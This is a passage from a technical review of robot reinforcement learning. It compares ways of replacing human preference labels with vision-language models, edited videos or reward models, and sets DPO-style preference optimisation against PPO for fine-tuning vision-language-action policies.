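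A further test on a few tasks used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle to compare single images. With 10,000 Gemini labels, ROVED matched the performance of an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, with 20,000. Gemini took about five seconds per query and the embedding model less than a hundredth of a second, so halving the number of Gemini queries saved about 14 hours if they ran one after another. This version used neither human labels nor the environment reward, but the test compared it with another method that relied on Gemini, not with one that used correct labels.

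### PrefVLM and reuse across tasks

ROVED extends an earlier method, PrefVLM. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested PrefVLM on five Meta-World tasks. On every task, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE's results with 1,000 labels instead of 2,000. The paper calls these labels human, but again describes no annotators.

The smaller budgets make the Drawer Open result harder to interpret. PEBBLE's original experiments used 25,000 to 50,000 labels for this task, so with 2,000 labels it may have been a weak baseline. ROVED's larger reduction there was measured at a more realistic budget.

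The PrefVLM experiments also showed that filtering did not remove the need for the oracle. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a reward model only on the embedding model's labels, policies failed with or without the filter. The filter relies on the reward model, so if that model has learned from bad labels, the filter can reject good ones. A few hundred reliable answers at the start prevent this.

An embedding model adapted on one task can also reduce the number of labels needed for a related task. PrefVLM adapted its model on closing a door and then used it to close a drawer, and likewise went from closing a window to opening one. In both cases, 500 labels on the new task matched PEBBLE's results with 2,000. In a similar test, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer labels than PEBBLE, in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000. These counts appear to leave out the oracle labels for the first task, so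 the overall reduction depends on how many related tasks follow.

### PLARE: training a policy on Gemini's labels

Luu and colleagues' method, PLARE, has no oracle and no reward model. It uses Gemini's comparisons for offline learning through contrastive preference learning (CPL), which scores a clip by how likely the policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$S = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

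Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, γ is the discount and α is a constant. These scores replace the summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, and an extra constant scales down the score of the rejected clip. Training then makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

Each Meta-World task had 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. The table compares three policies per task: one that cloned the recordings without labels, one that used 10,000 comparisons by Gemini, and one that used true labels from a program.

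| Task | Gemini's labels that were correct | Success, cloning | Success, Gemini's labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Door Open | 70% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | 73% | 51.9% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

On average, Gemini's labels produced about 70% of the improvement that true labels did. Accuracy alone does not explain the differences between tasks. About 30% of the labels were wrong on Drawer Open, Sweep Into and Door Open, but Gemini's labels produced 92% of the possible improvement on Drawer Open and only about half on the other two. This is possibly because Gemini's mistakes followed a pattern on some tasks, which does more harm than random errors.

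If the errors are random, we can estimate how much human work the labels replace. At an error rate of 30%, 10,000 labels contain about as much information as 1,200 correct ones. A person who errs 10% of the time would need to give about 2,200 answers to match that, which would take two to three hours. Gemini took ten hours but needed no supervision.

Luu and colleagues also found that leaving out ties improved success on all four tasks, by one to five percentage points. Ties from a scripted teacher seemed to help in the B-Pref experiments, but those ties meant the two rewards were close. Gemini may label a pair a tie because three small images do not show the difference.

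PLARE uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, to limit the damage from wrong labels. Luu and colleagues chose the dropout rate for each task based on the resulting success in the simulator. A laboratory without an automatic success test could not choose it this way, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

RL-VLM-F learned a reward model from the same Gemini labels and averaged 61.7%. Skipping the reward model seems to have helped, although Luu and colleagues suggest that the reward model needed more tuning. They also tested PLARE on picking up a banana and opening a drawer with a real Sawyer arm, using 100 recorded attempts and 1,000 comparisons. It succeeded more often than the other methods, but each policy had only ten trials per task.

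### CLIFT: 100 human labels to choose among machine-made rewards

Human labels can also correct a model's rewards instead of replacing its labels. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot that packs a box, inserts a bottle into a cup carrier and passes a plate from one hand to the other. The robot should finish each task and also grip cleanly, move smoothly and make safe contact. Chen and colleagues note that an uncalibrated model tends to reward visible progress and miss poor execution.

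One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts, shown side by side from three camera angles. The attempts included people's remote-control demonstrations, some of which failed, and attempts by the first version of the policy. GPT-5.5 then produced 12 different reward sequences for each attempt. It gave every frame a score from 0 to 100, following a list of milestones and a list of failures that set the score to 0. It received the frames in shuffled order, so it could not just give later frames higher scores.

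A program picked one of the 12 sequences for each attempt so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. Suppose the expert preferred attempt A to attempt B, and GPT-5.5's totals ranged from 400 to 600 for A and from 500 to 700 for B. The program could pick a sequence totaling 580 for A and one totaling 520 for B, even though B's totals were generally higher. The chosen sequences then trained a smaller model to give a reward at every step. All three tasks shared this model, so the expert gave about 33 labels per task on average.

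This procedure uses very few labels, but it checks the rewards only loosely. The 100 pairs contain about 200 attempts, so most attempts appear in a single pair. With 12 sequences for each attempt in a pair, some combination will usually fit the expert's choice, but its rewards may not be right at each moment. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the calibrated rewards with GPT-5.5's unselected ones, so it is unclear how much the 100 labels contributed.

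The reward model then helped improve two VLAs, large pretrained policies that take images and an instruction and output actions. For each short stretch of movement, a program found stretches in other attempts that began from a similar-looking state. It marked the movement as positive if its reward was in the top 30% of that group and as negative otherwise. The VLA then trained on the movements together with their marks, and in use it always received the positive mark. After each of two rounds of 100 attempts per task, Chen and colleagues trained the policy again:

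| Task | Gemini Robotics On-Device, demonstrations only | After two rounds | $\pi_{0.5}$, demonstrations only | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box packing | 93% | 100% | 59% | 76% |
| Cup insertion | 70% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| Plate handover | 53% | 96% | 5% | 30% |

Using the reward at every step mattered most on the hardest task, the plate handover. When Chen and colleagues used the reward only to select the best 30% of whole attempts for the policy to copy, success was about 84% instead of 96%. With a reward at every step, the policy could also learn from good movements in failed attempts.

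Labeling was a small part of the human work. Even at a minute per pair, it would have taken less than two hours. People also spent two hours per task on demonstrations, wrote the scoring rules, and reset the scene for hundreds of attempts.

### Robometer: pairs made by editing videos

A reward model can also learn from pairs that neither a person nor a model has labelled. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, mostly build such pairs from existing recordings, using three rules:

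- **Rewinding.** The program takes a stretch of a successful video and makes a worse version by running it forwards and then partly backwards, or by reversing all of it. In a rewound drawer video, the drawer opens and then closes again.
- **Mixing tasks.** It pairs videos of two different tasks and picks one of the two instructions. The video that matches the instruction is better.
- **Comparing outcomes.** For attempts at the same task, a success is better than a failure, and an attempt with a higher progress score is better than one with a lower score.

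The rewinding rule creates examples of failures that robots often produce, such as putting an object back where it came from. It can mislabel videos when a task looks the same in both directions. A reversed video of a robot stirring a pot still shows stirring, but the rule labels it as worse.

Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Its training minimises the sum of three losses:

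$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

The preference loss is the cross-entropy for choosing the better of two videos. The progress loss compares the model's progress estimate for each frame with a target, and the success loss does the same for its estimate of whether the task is complete. In a demonstration, the progress target rises evenly from 0 to 1, so a frame halfway through has a target of 0.5. The model receives eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so it cannot use duration as a clue to quality.

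Progress targets do not work for failed attempts. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it and reaches for it again, it is hard to say whether the last frame is worth 0.2 or 0.5. The preference loss requires only the judgment that the attempt was worse than a success, which is easy to make. Comparisons therefore let the model learn from failures that a model trained only on progress would have to leave out. After training, Robometer can score a single video frame by frame, and these scores serve as the reward.

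Its training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 140,000 come from collections that include failures. The set includes some human judgement, because 12,379 trajectories come from RoboArena, where people compared policies and gave each attempt a progress score.

### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model without comparisons and without failures. They tested these versions on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and on recordings from real scenes that were not in the training data. The ranking score, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, 0 if its order is no better than chance, and −1 if the order is reversed.

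| Training | Ranking, LIBERO | Ranking, real scenes | Gap between successes and failures, real scenes | Correlation with time in successful videos, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.31 means that the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. The score rose from 0.31 to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the training data, so the model learned something about real failures from the edited and mixed pairs alone.

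The last column barely changes. Even the model trained only on progress gave steadily rising scores to successful videos, but it gave failures almost the same final score as successes. A test on successful videos alone would have missed this problem, and a policy trained on such a reward would have been rewarded little more for success than for failure.

The better rankings also led to faster learning. On two LIBERO tasks that were new to the reward model, Liang and colleagues trained policies on each version's rewards and on the environment's sparse reward. Policies trained on the full version's rewards needed between a quarter and half as many steps as those trained on the sparse reward. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that a policy can eventually learn from the sparse reward, so the experiment measures learning speed and not whether a task is learnable.

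### How well models score robot videos

Models can learn about failure from edited single videos as well as from comparisons. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had models score whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). They created failures from successful recordings by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf.

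They tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose scores a person had checked. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for reasoning about robots, came eleventh at 0.91. The other models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Errors vary widely between robots and scenes, which averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. A model with a good average may therefore work poorly with a laboratory's own robot and camera, so the laboratory should first check it on some attempts of known quality.

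Removing the edited failures from the training data raised the 4B model's error on the benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45. But most of the benchmark consists of edited videos of the same kind. On the RoboArena part, which contains real failures, the error was 0.81 with edited failures in the training data and 0.80 without. Lee and colleagues conclude that edited failures help a model generalise to more robots and scenes. This is plausible, but the test does not distinguish such generalisation from recognising familiar kinds of edits.

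Robometer's results on real failures are stronger evidence that editing helps. Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, and it scored 0.55 on ranking, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. The larger training set raised Robometer's score to 0.64, so more of its advantage over RoboReward came from the extra data than from the method.

### Robot learning with these rewards

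Both teams used their models as the reward for training real robots with DSRL, an algorithm that leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns to choose the random numbers from which the policy generates actions. Liang and colleagues tested the first two tasks in the table and Lee and colleagues tested the other two, so the two teams' results are not directly comparable. Each result is from 20 trials.

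| Task | Before training | Human success labels | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage task | 20% | – | 85% | 55% | – |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 70% | 20% | – |
| Moving a toy onto a towel | 5% | 75% | – | 50% | 10% |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 90% | – | 80% | 45% |

On the one-stage task, training took at most 45 minutes, and Robometer led by 17 successes to 11. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's mixed-task pairs train it to avoid this error. In offline learning on two tasks with a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, the success rate with Robometer's rewards was on average 2.4 times that of the best alternative.

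Only Lee and colleagues included human feedback, which consisted of success-or-failure labels rather than comparisons. RoboReward achieved 64% of the improvement from human labels on the toy task and 88% on the drawer task. Neither team trained a policy on human comparisons of that policy's attempts, so the experiments do not show how many such comparisons a model's rewards could replace.

### When a person is still needed

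Preference pairs made by a vision-language model or by editing videos can replace human labels when the goal is a visible result that many existing recordings show. Robometer needed no new preference labels for the tasks in the table, and its rewards improved the policies considerably. Most of its training recordings are human demonstrations, but the work of collecting them is spread across everyone who later uses the model.

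These pairs are much less useful for teaching how a robot should do a task. In PEBBLE's experiments, a person's labels taught Walker to use both legs instead of hopping on one. Rewinding could not have taught this, because it only shows that hopping forwards is better than hopping forwards and then back. The progress targets have the same limitation because they rise from 0 to 1 for both careful and rough demonstrations, so they don't train the model to score the careful ones higher. Someone has to express that preference, either through labels, as in CLIFT, or through a written description that a model can apply to images.

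Human labels are also still needed when the model is weak. The embedding models in ROVED and PrefVLM failed without an oracle, but when combined with one they cut the oracle's labeling work by at least half. A stronger model such as Gemini can provide all the labels for some tasks, but on Sweep Into and Door Open, results with its labels were 14 to 19 percentage points below those with true labels. A few hundred human labels would show in advance whether a model is accurate enough for a task and whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

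Replacing the human judge on a real robot may save less work than it seems. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, each policy trained for 6,000 steps in attempts of up to 70 steps, so a person had to judge at least 86 attempts. Judging them takes a few minutes if the person is already watching. Robometer removed this work, but someone still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

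## Preference optimisation against reward-driven PPO in simulation

Robometer and CLIFT trained a reward model and used it to improve a pretrained policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Since 2024, several teams have tried DPO on VLAs in simulation, and PPO with the environment reward has done far better, in one comparison by almost 50 percentage points. In all these tests, a program made the pairs from success signals or hidden rewards, so the tests compare training algorithms and the data they use, not human judgement with rewards.

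### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO began as a way to fine-tune language models. Its goal is to raise the reward without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the policy before fine-tuning. Let $r(\zeta)$ be the reward of a whole trajectory ζ, and let β set how strongly training penalises departures from the reference policy. For a given starting situation, the best policy gives each trajectory the probability

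$$\pi^*(\zeta) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)\, e^{r(\zeta)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(\zeta) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The reward is now a statement about the policy, so a separate network for it is unnecessary. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula for a pair of robot trajectories. If both begin in the same situation, they share the same *Z*, which cancels. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the world responds to each action, but those responses have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel too. Only the action probabilities remain:

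$$M(\zeta) = \sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(M_w - M_l)}}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step *t*, $a_t$ is its action, and $M_w$ and $M_l$ are the sums for the preferred and rejected trajectories. The loss resembles PLARE's, except that it measures each action's probability relative to the reference policy.

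Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both sums are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes every action in a 50-step preferred trajectory 10% more likely and every action in a 50-step rejected one 10% less likely, the sums become 4.8 and −5.3. With β = 0.1, the predicted probability of the label is then 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

Every action in a trajectory gets the same training signal. If the robot in the preferred trajectory fumbles twice before putting the carrot on the plate, training reinforces the fumbles as much as the final placement.

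The derivation also assumes that the policy can choose its trajectory. This is true if actions have predictable results, but a policy can't control chance events, such as a cup slipping. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out that DPO's justification therefore extends only to tasks without such randomness, and that it requires each pair of trajectories to start from the same state.

### What PPO does with the same attempt

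PPO needs a number for each action instead of a label for each pair. A critic network estimates *V*, the return that the robot can expect from its current situation. The surprise at step *t* is the difference between what happened and what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage $A_t$ adds up this surprise and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. Suppose the critic estimates a return of 0.4, the gripper then closes on the carrot for a reward of 0.1, and the critic's estimate rises to 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the surprise is 0.1 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the robot later drops the carrot and the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the surprise is −0.5. PPO can thus make the grasp more likely and the drop less likely, even though both belong to one failed attempt.

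For each action, PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that made the attempt. With ε = 0.2, a good action gains nothing further once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. These updates are reliable only close to the policy that produced the data, so PPO soon needs new attempts.

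Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another method from language model training, also uses new attempts but has no critic. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. In the simplest version, actions in the successful attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and those in the failed attempts −0.58.

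| | PPO | GRPO | Trajectory-level DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Attempts by the current policy | Groups of attempts by the current policy | Pairs of recorded attempts |
| After an update | Collects new attempts | Collects new attempts | Reuses the same pairs |
| Needs from the environment | Constant access and a reward | Constant access and a reward | Nothing during training, but recordings and labels beforehand |
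| Extra network | Critic | None | Frozen reference policy |

DPO can also train on new pairs collected after each round, which makes it more like PPO. It then needs continued access to the environment and a source of labels that can label new pairs as fast as they are collected.

### OpenVLA with three algorithms

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open VLA with about seven billion parameters, using PPO, GRPO and trajectory-level DPO. In the simulated task, a WidowX arm receives one camera image per step and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". Each attempt randomly selects one of 16 objects, one of 16 tables, and the positions of the object and plate. The robot earns 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it successfully.

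OpenVLA did poorly on this task at first, so the team trained it on 140 demonstrations from a motion planner and a smaller robot policy. This warm-up roughly halved the number of environment steps that PPO needed, although PPO reached similar performance without it.

For DPO, a program compared pairs of recorded trajectories and labelled the one that had earned more reward as preferred. The paper does not give the number of pairs. It uses the loss from *GRAPE* but not its richer scoring of trajectories, so that all three algorithms learned from the same sparse reward.

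PPO did clearly better than both alternatives, which struggled to learn. Liu and colleagues offer two reasons for DPO's poor results. The first is that a sparse reward gives little information about which of two trajectories is better. For example, two attempts that never grasp the object both earn 0, even if one gripper came within a centimetre of it. The second is that the recordings stop matching the robot's behaviour as the policy changes. If the new policy approaches the carrot from the left and all the recorded attempts came from the right, the recorded pairs give no information about what to do next.

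Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately, and each algorithm had only two runs. The sparse reward can't be the whole explanation, since PPO learned from the same reward. PPO also had a critic and a steady supply of new attempts, in which successes became more common as the policy improved. Training DPO on new pairs from the latest policy would have shown how much of the gap came from old data.

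The team suspects that GRPO suffered because each action changes the situation for the next one, which makes its advantage estimates unstable. Neither starting every attempt in a group from the same state nor counting zero rewards differently closed the gap. This ranking may not apply to other set-ups. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite later work that improved VLAs with GRPO. Their training software supports both algorithms, and they used it to train one policy that succeeds 98% of the time across 130 tasks in LIBERO and another that succeeds 98% of the time across 25 tasks in ManiSkill, the simulator that Liu and colleagues used.

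Liu and colleagues then compared PPO with ordinary imitation of up to 64,000 demonstrations. Imitation stopped improving at about 16,000, so they used that version as the baseline. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs:

| Test | 16,000 demonstrations | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New tables | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
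| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

PPO overtook the baseline on new objects and tables after about 400,000 environment steps. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 315,000 steps, so PPO needed about a quarter more. The largest gains were on tests that require recovery from an unexpected position. The motion planner's demonstrations contained few failures to recover from, whereas a policy trained with PPO makes mistakes during training and can learn from them. Full training took about 42 hours on one graphics card.

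### GRAPE: a better ranking of the same attempts

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for cases in which so much practice is too expensive. Their starting policy was OpenVLA, trained on 100 simulated demonstrations. It attempted each task five times, and a program ranked the attempts by

$$R = 0.01\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.01\,R_{\text{ext}} + 2\,I$$

*I* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{self}}$ is the log-probability that the policy gives to its own actions in the attempt. $R_{\text{ext}}$ measures how well the robot performed each stage of the task. A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each. When the robot grasps a grape, for example, the cost is the distance between the gripper and the centre of the grape. $R_{\text{ext}}$ is the product of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over the stages, so a bad early stage lowers the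 score of the whole attempt.

The best and worst attempts at a task then form a pair. The simulated dataset had 80 trajectories, so the policy learned from 16 pairs if that figure counts all five attempts at each task, or 40 if it counts only the selected attempts.

The table shows average success in SimplerEnv, a simulator built to reproduce results from real robots. It covers the four original tasks and variations with new objects, shapes and instructions:

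| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.5% |
| DPO on single steps | 33.7% |
| Whole trajectories, random success paired with random failure | 34.6% |
| GRAPE, one round | 43.1% |
| GRAPE, three rounds | 44.9% |

The paper's headline figures, such as a 52% improvement on familiar tasks, are relative gains. One round of GRAPE added about 14 percentage points on average here.

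The third row is closest to what Liu and colleagues did, because it uses only the success signal to form pairs. It gained five points, while the full ranking gained almost 14. This supports their suspicion that success alone distinguishes trajectories too coarsely, and suggests the trajectory loss can do better than their test showed. Even so, GRAPE failed on more than half its attempts.

The source of the extra gain is less clear. Without $R_{\text{ext}}$, average success fell from 43.1% to 36.8%. But if costs are never negative, $R_{\text{ext}}$ can't exceed 1, so with a weight of 0.01 it adds at most 0.01 to the score, compared with 2 for success. A term that small could hardly ever change which attempt ranked first. The difference may be due to chance, or the experiment may have used different weights from those in the paper.

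New pairs from the improved policy also helped surprisingly little, adding less than two points over the second and third rounds combined. If old data were the main obstacle, fresh attempts should have helped more. However, the program had five attempts per task to choose from, so few of them may have been good.

### STARE-VLA: 100 attempts against 10,000

In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared preference optimisation with PPO on two pretrained policies and two simulators. They made 50 preference pairs per task. For each pair, they sampled two recorded trajectories and preferred the one with the higher total reward, typically a success over a failure. Each PPO run used 600,000 environment steps.

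They also tested a version of each method that divides a task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Fixed rules detect the boundaries from positions in the simulator. For the PPO version, each stage has a potential Φ that rises as the robot gets closer to the stage's goal, and the reward becomes

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Ng and colleagues studied this kind of shaping in 1999. For the DPO version, the program compares two trajectories stage by stage, and compares them on a stage only if both completed the previous one. A trajectory that grasps the block well and then misses the stack can therefore lose on placing without losing on grasping.

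The table shows average success over four tasks in each simulator. For reward-driven training without stages, Xu and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' PPO method to OpenVLA and a similar online method to $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Training | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | $\pi_{0.5}$, SimplerEnv | $\pi_{0.5}$, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.7% | 15.0% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
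| GRAPE | 43.9% | 18.0% | 53.6% | 22.6% |
| Pairs compared by stage | 51.6% | 20.8% | 60.5% | 27.7% |
| Reward-driven training | 92.5% | 70.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| PPO with stage rewards | 94.6% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| Pairs by stage, then PPO with stage rewards | 98.0% | 96.4% | 91.5% | 89.9% |

GRAPE gained two or three points on OpenVLA and lost three or four on $\pi_{0.5}$. Comparing stages did better, gaining 2 to 10 points over demonstrations alone. More than two thirds of its lead over GRAPE on OpenVLA in SimplerEnv came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 23% to 44%. Comparing whole trajectories gives the policy little information about a task like this, in which most of the movement is easy and a small error at the end makes the attempt fail.

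The formula for comparing stages subtracts a cost, such as the average distance between gripper and object, from each stage's score. Xu and colleagues say that this concentrates training on the stages where the two trajectories differ most, but the formula as printed seems to do the opposite. If the preferred trajectory has a much lower cost, the subtraction already raises the label's predicted probability, so the gradient becomes smaller.

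Xu and colleagues found that GRAPE raised OpenVLA's success rate in SimplerEnv by 2 points, from 42% to 44%, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 15 points, from 28% to 43%, on the same four tasks. The final rates are nearly identical, so the preference pairs may mostly have made up for weaker training on demonstrations in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The studies also used different data, since Zhang and colleagues' pairs came from the policy they were training and Xu and colleagues' pairs in SimplerEnv came from Octo, a different robot policy. Octo's mistakes are not necessarily the ones that need correcting in OpenVLA.

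The amounts of experience differed even more. In SimplerEnv, attempts last up to 60 steps, so 50 pairs contain at most 6,000 steps. PPO collected 6,000 steps for every update, using 100 copies of the simulator, and made 100 updates. All the pairs for a task therefore contained no more steps than one of PPO's 100 batches. PPO's lead of 49 points over GRAPE came after 10,000 or more attempts, so it does not show that PPO would also win with 100.

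With 100 attempts, preference pairs might well be a better choice than PPO. A single PPO update would probably have changed the policy very little, while training on stage-by-stage pairs added ten points. None of these studies compared the two methods with so few attempts, and a fair comparison would also have to count the attempts used for testing. Xu and colleagues checked the preference-trained policy in the simulator every 1,000 training steps, up to 50 times, and reported the best version, which a laboratory limited to 100 attempts could not do.

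In the last row of the table, training on pairs before PPO added three to seven points over PPO with stage rewards alone, which suggests that the two methods can work together. The policy also had more training in total, and that may explain some of the gain.

### Ten trajectories and 45 pairs

Assmus and colleagues tested preference methods that collect new data after every update. They trained small policies from random weights on the simulated bodies Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. In each of 100 updates, the policy made ten attempts, which gave 45 possible pairs. A program compared them using the hidden reward.

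As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, a perfect teacher's answers to these 45 pairs amount to a ranking. A ranking of ten attempts contains at most 21.8 bits, rather than the 45 that independent answers could contain. The sizes of the gaps are also partly redundant, because nine of them determine the other 36.

The extra pairs still help if answers are noisy. When errors are independent and equally large, combining all 45 comparisons makes the estimated gap between two attempts less than half as uncertain as one direct comparison would. But the additional answers provide no information about behaviour outside the ten attempts. If an ant lands well once by chance, that attempt may win all nine of its comparisons.

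The program also answered each question 50 times, with random errors, so that the share of answers would show the size of the gap. That makes 2,250 answers per update and 225,000 per training run. Even at the pace people managed in 2017 with clips of one to two seconds, a person would need 190 to 310 hours to give the answers for one run.

The new method, SP3O, compares segments instead of whole attempts. It estimates the gap *D* between two segments of *L* steps from the share of favourable answers and then maximises, roughly,

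$$D \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

where the actions are those of the first segment. If that segment was better, *D* is positive and its actions become more likely. If it was worse, they become less likely. The full version includes a similar factor for the second segment and clips the ratios as PPO does. It needs neither a reward model nor a critic.

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that use whole trajectories. Online DPO trains on new pairs after every update, P3O uses clipped ratios like SP3O's, and ZPG changes the policy slightly at random and uses comparisons to decide whether the change helped. The table shows how the final reward per step changed as attempts became longer, based on 100 runs per setting:

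| Body | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest trajectories, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths gave the best result on each of the three bodies. Online DPO got worse with longer trajectories on two bodies even though it used fresh data throughout, so old data is not DPO's only problem. A label on a longer trajectory covers more actions and gives less information about each one.

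SP3O had advantages that a person could not easily provide. Assmus and colleagues gave every method that compared all ten attempts the same amount of footage, so shorter clips meant more questions. When each attempt lasts 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of whole attempts contain as much footage as 900 pairs of 50-step segments. With 50 answers per pair, the segments needed 45,000 answers per update, compared with 2,250 for whole attempts.

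The simulated teacher also added the actual discounted reward from the rest of the attempt to each clip's score. On Ant and HalfCheetah, about 95% of a five-step clip's score comes from after the clip if the reward is steady and the attempt continues for long enough. Assmus and colleagues argue that people do judge where a movement is heading, which fits Knox and colleagues' findings, but nobody could predict the rest of the attempt this accurately from five steps.

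The SP3O paper acknowledges that the method requires extensive feedback throughout training and therefore suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get. The experiments did not include PPO trained on the true reward, so the results rank methods that learn from comparisons but do not show how close any of them comes to the performance of PPO trained on the environment reward.

### Pairs without human information

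When a program labels pairs by ranking successes above failures, each label contains only information already in the two success signals. PPO receives those signals directly. It also learns from attempts that the program would leave out of the pairs, such as a tenth success when there are no failures left to compare it with. Converting rewards into preferences therefore adds no information and can discard some. B-Pref's scripted teachers have the same limitation because they also derive their preferences from rewards.

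Human labels could change the result because people can distinguish between attempts that earn the same reward, as the person who taught Walker to use both legs did. GRAPE comes closest to adding this kind of information when it tests goals other than task completion. When Zhang and colleagues changed the scoring settings to emphasise safety, the collision rate in simulation was 46%, compared with 67% for the original policy and 60% for the version trained to complete tasks. Success was 37%, compared with 43% for the task-completion version. When they emphasised efficiency, attempts shortened from 73 steps to 65. Trajectory pairs can therefore teach a policy to do a task in a particular way, as well as to complete it. But the preferences came from the researchers' instructions and GPT-4o's code, and a formula that penalises collisions is itself a reward, so PPO could have trained on it directly.

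To compare human labels with environment rewards, researchers would need to train three policies with the same number of attempts each. Two would learn from human labels on the same attempts, one with DPO and the other with PPO and a reward model. The third would learn from the environment reward with PPO. In simulation, where 10,000 attempts are easy to run, PPO would probably still be the best way to teach a goal that the simulator can score. On a real robot, somebody may have to reset the scene 10,000 times, so the ability to learn from 100 recorded attempts is much more useful.

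## Fine-tuning real robots with success labels or preferences

At a minute per attempt, including the reset, 10,000 attempts on a real robot would take about four working weeks. Recent systems for reward-driven fine-tuning need far fewer, roughly 50 to 1,000 per task. They start from a VLA that already succeeds fairly often and use algorithms that, like SAC, keep learning from old experience.

A simulator can check whether a plug is in its socket, but in a laboratory a person often has to watch each attempt and mark it as a success or a failure. Training with these marks as the reward is still reinforcement learning, but it relies on human labels, as preference learning does.

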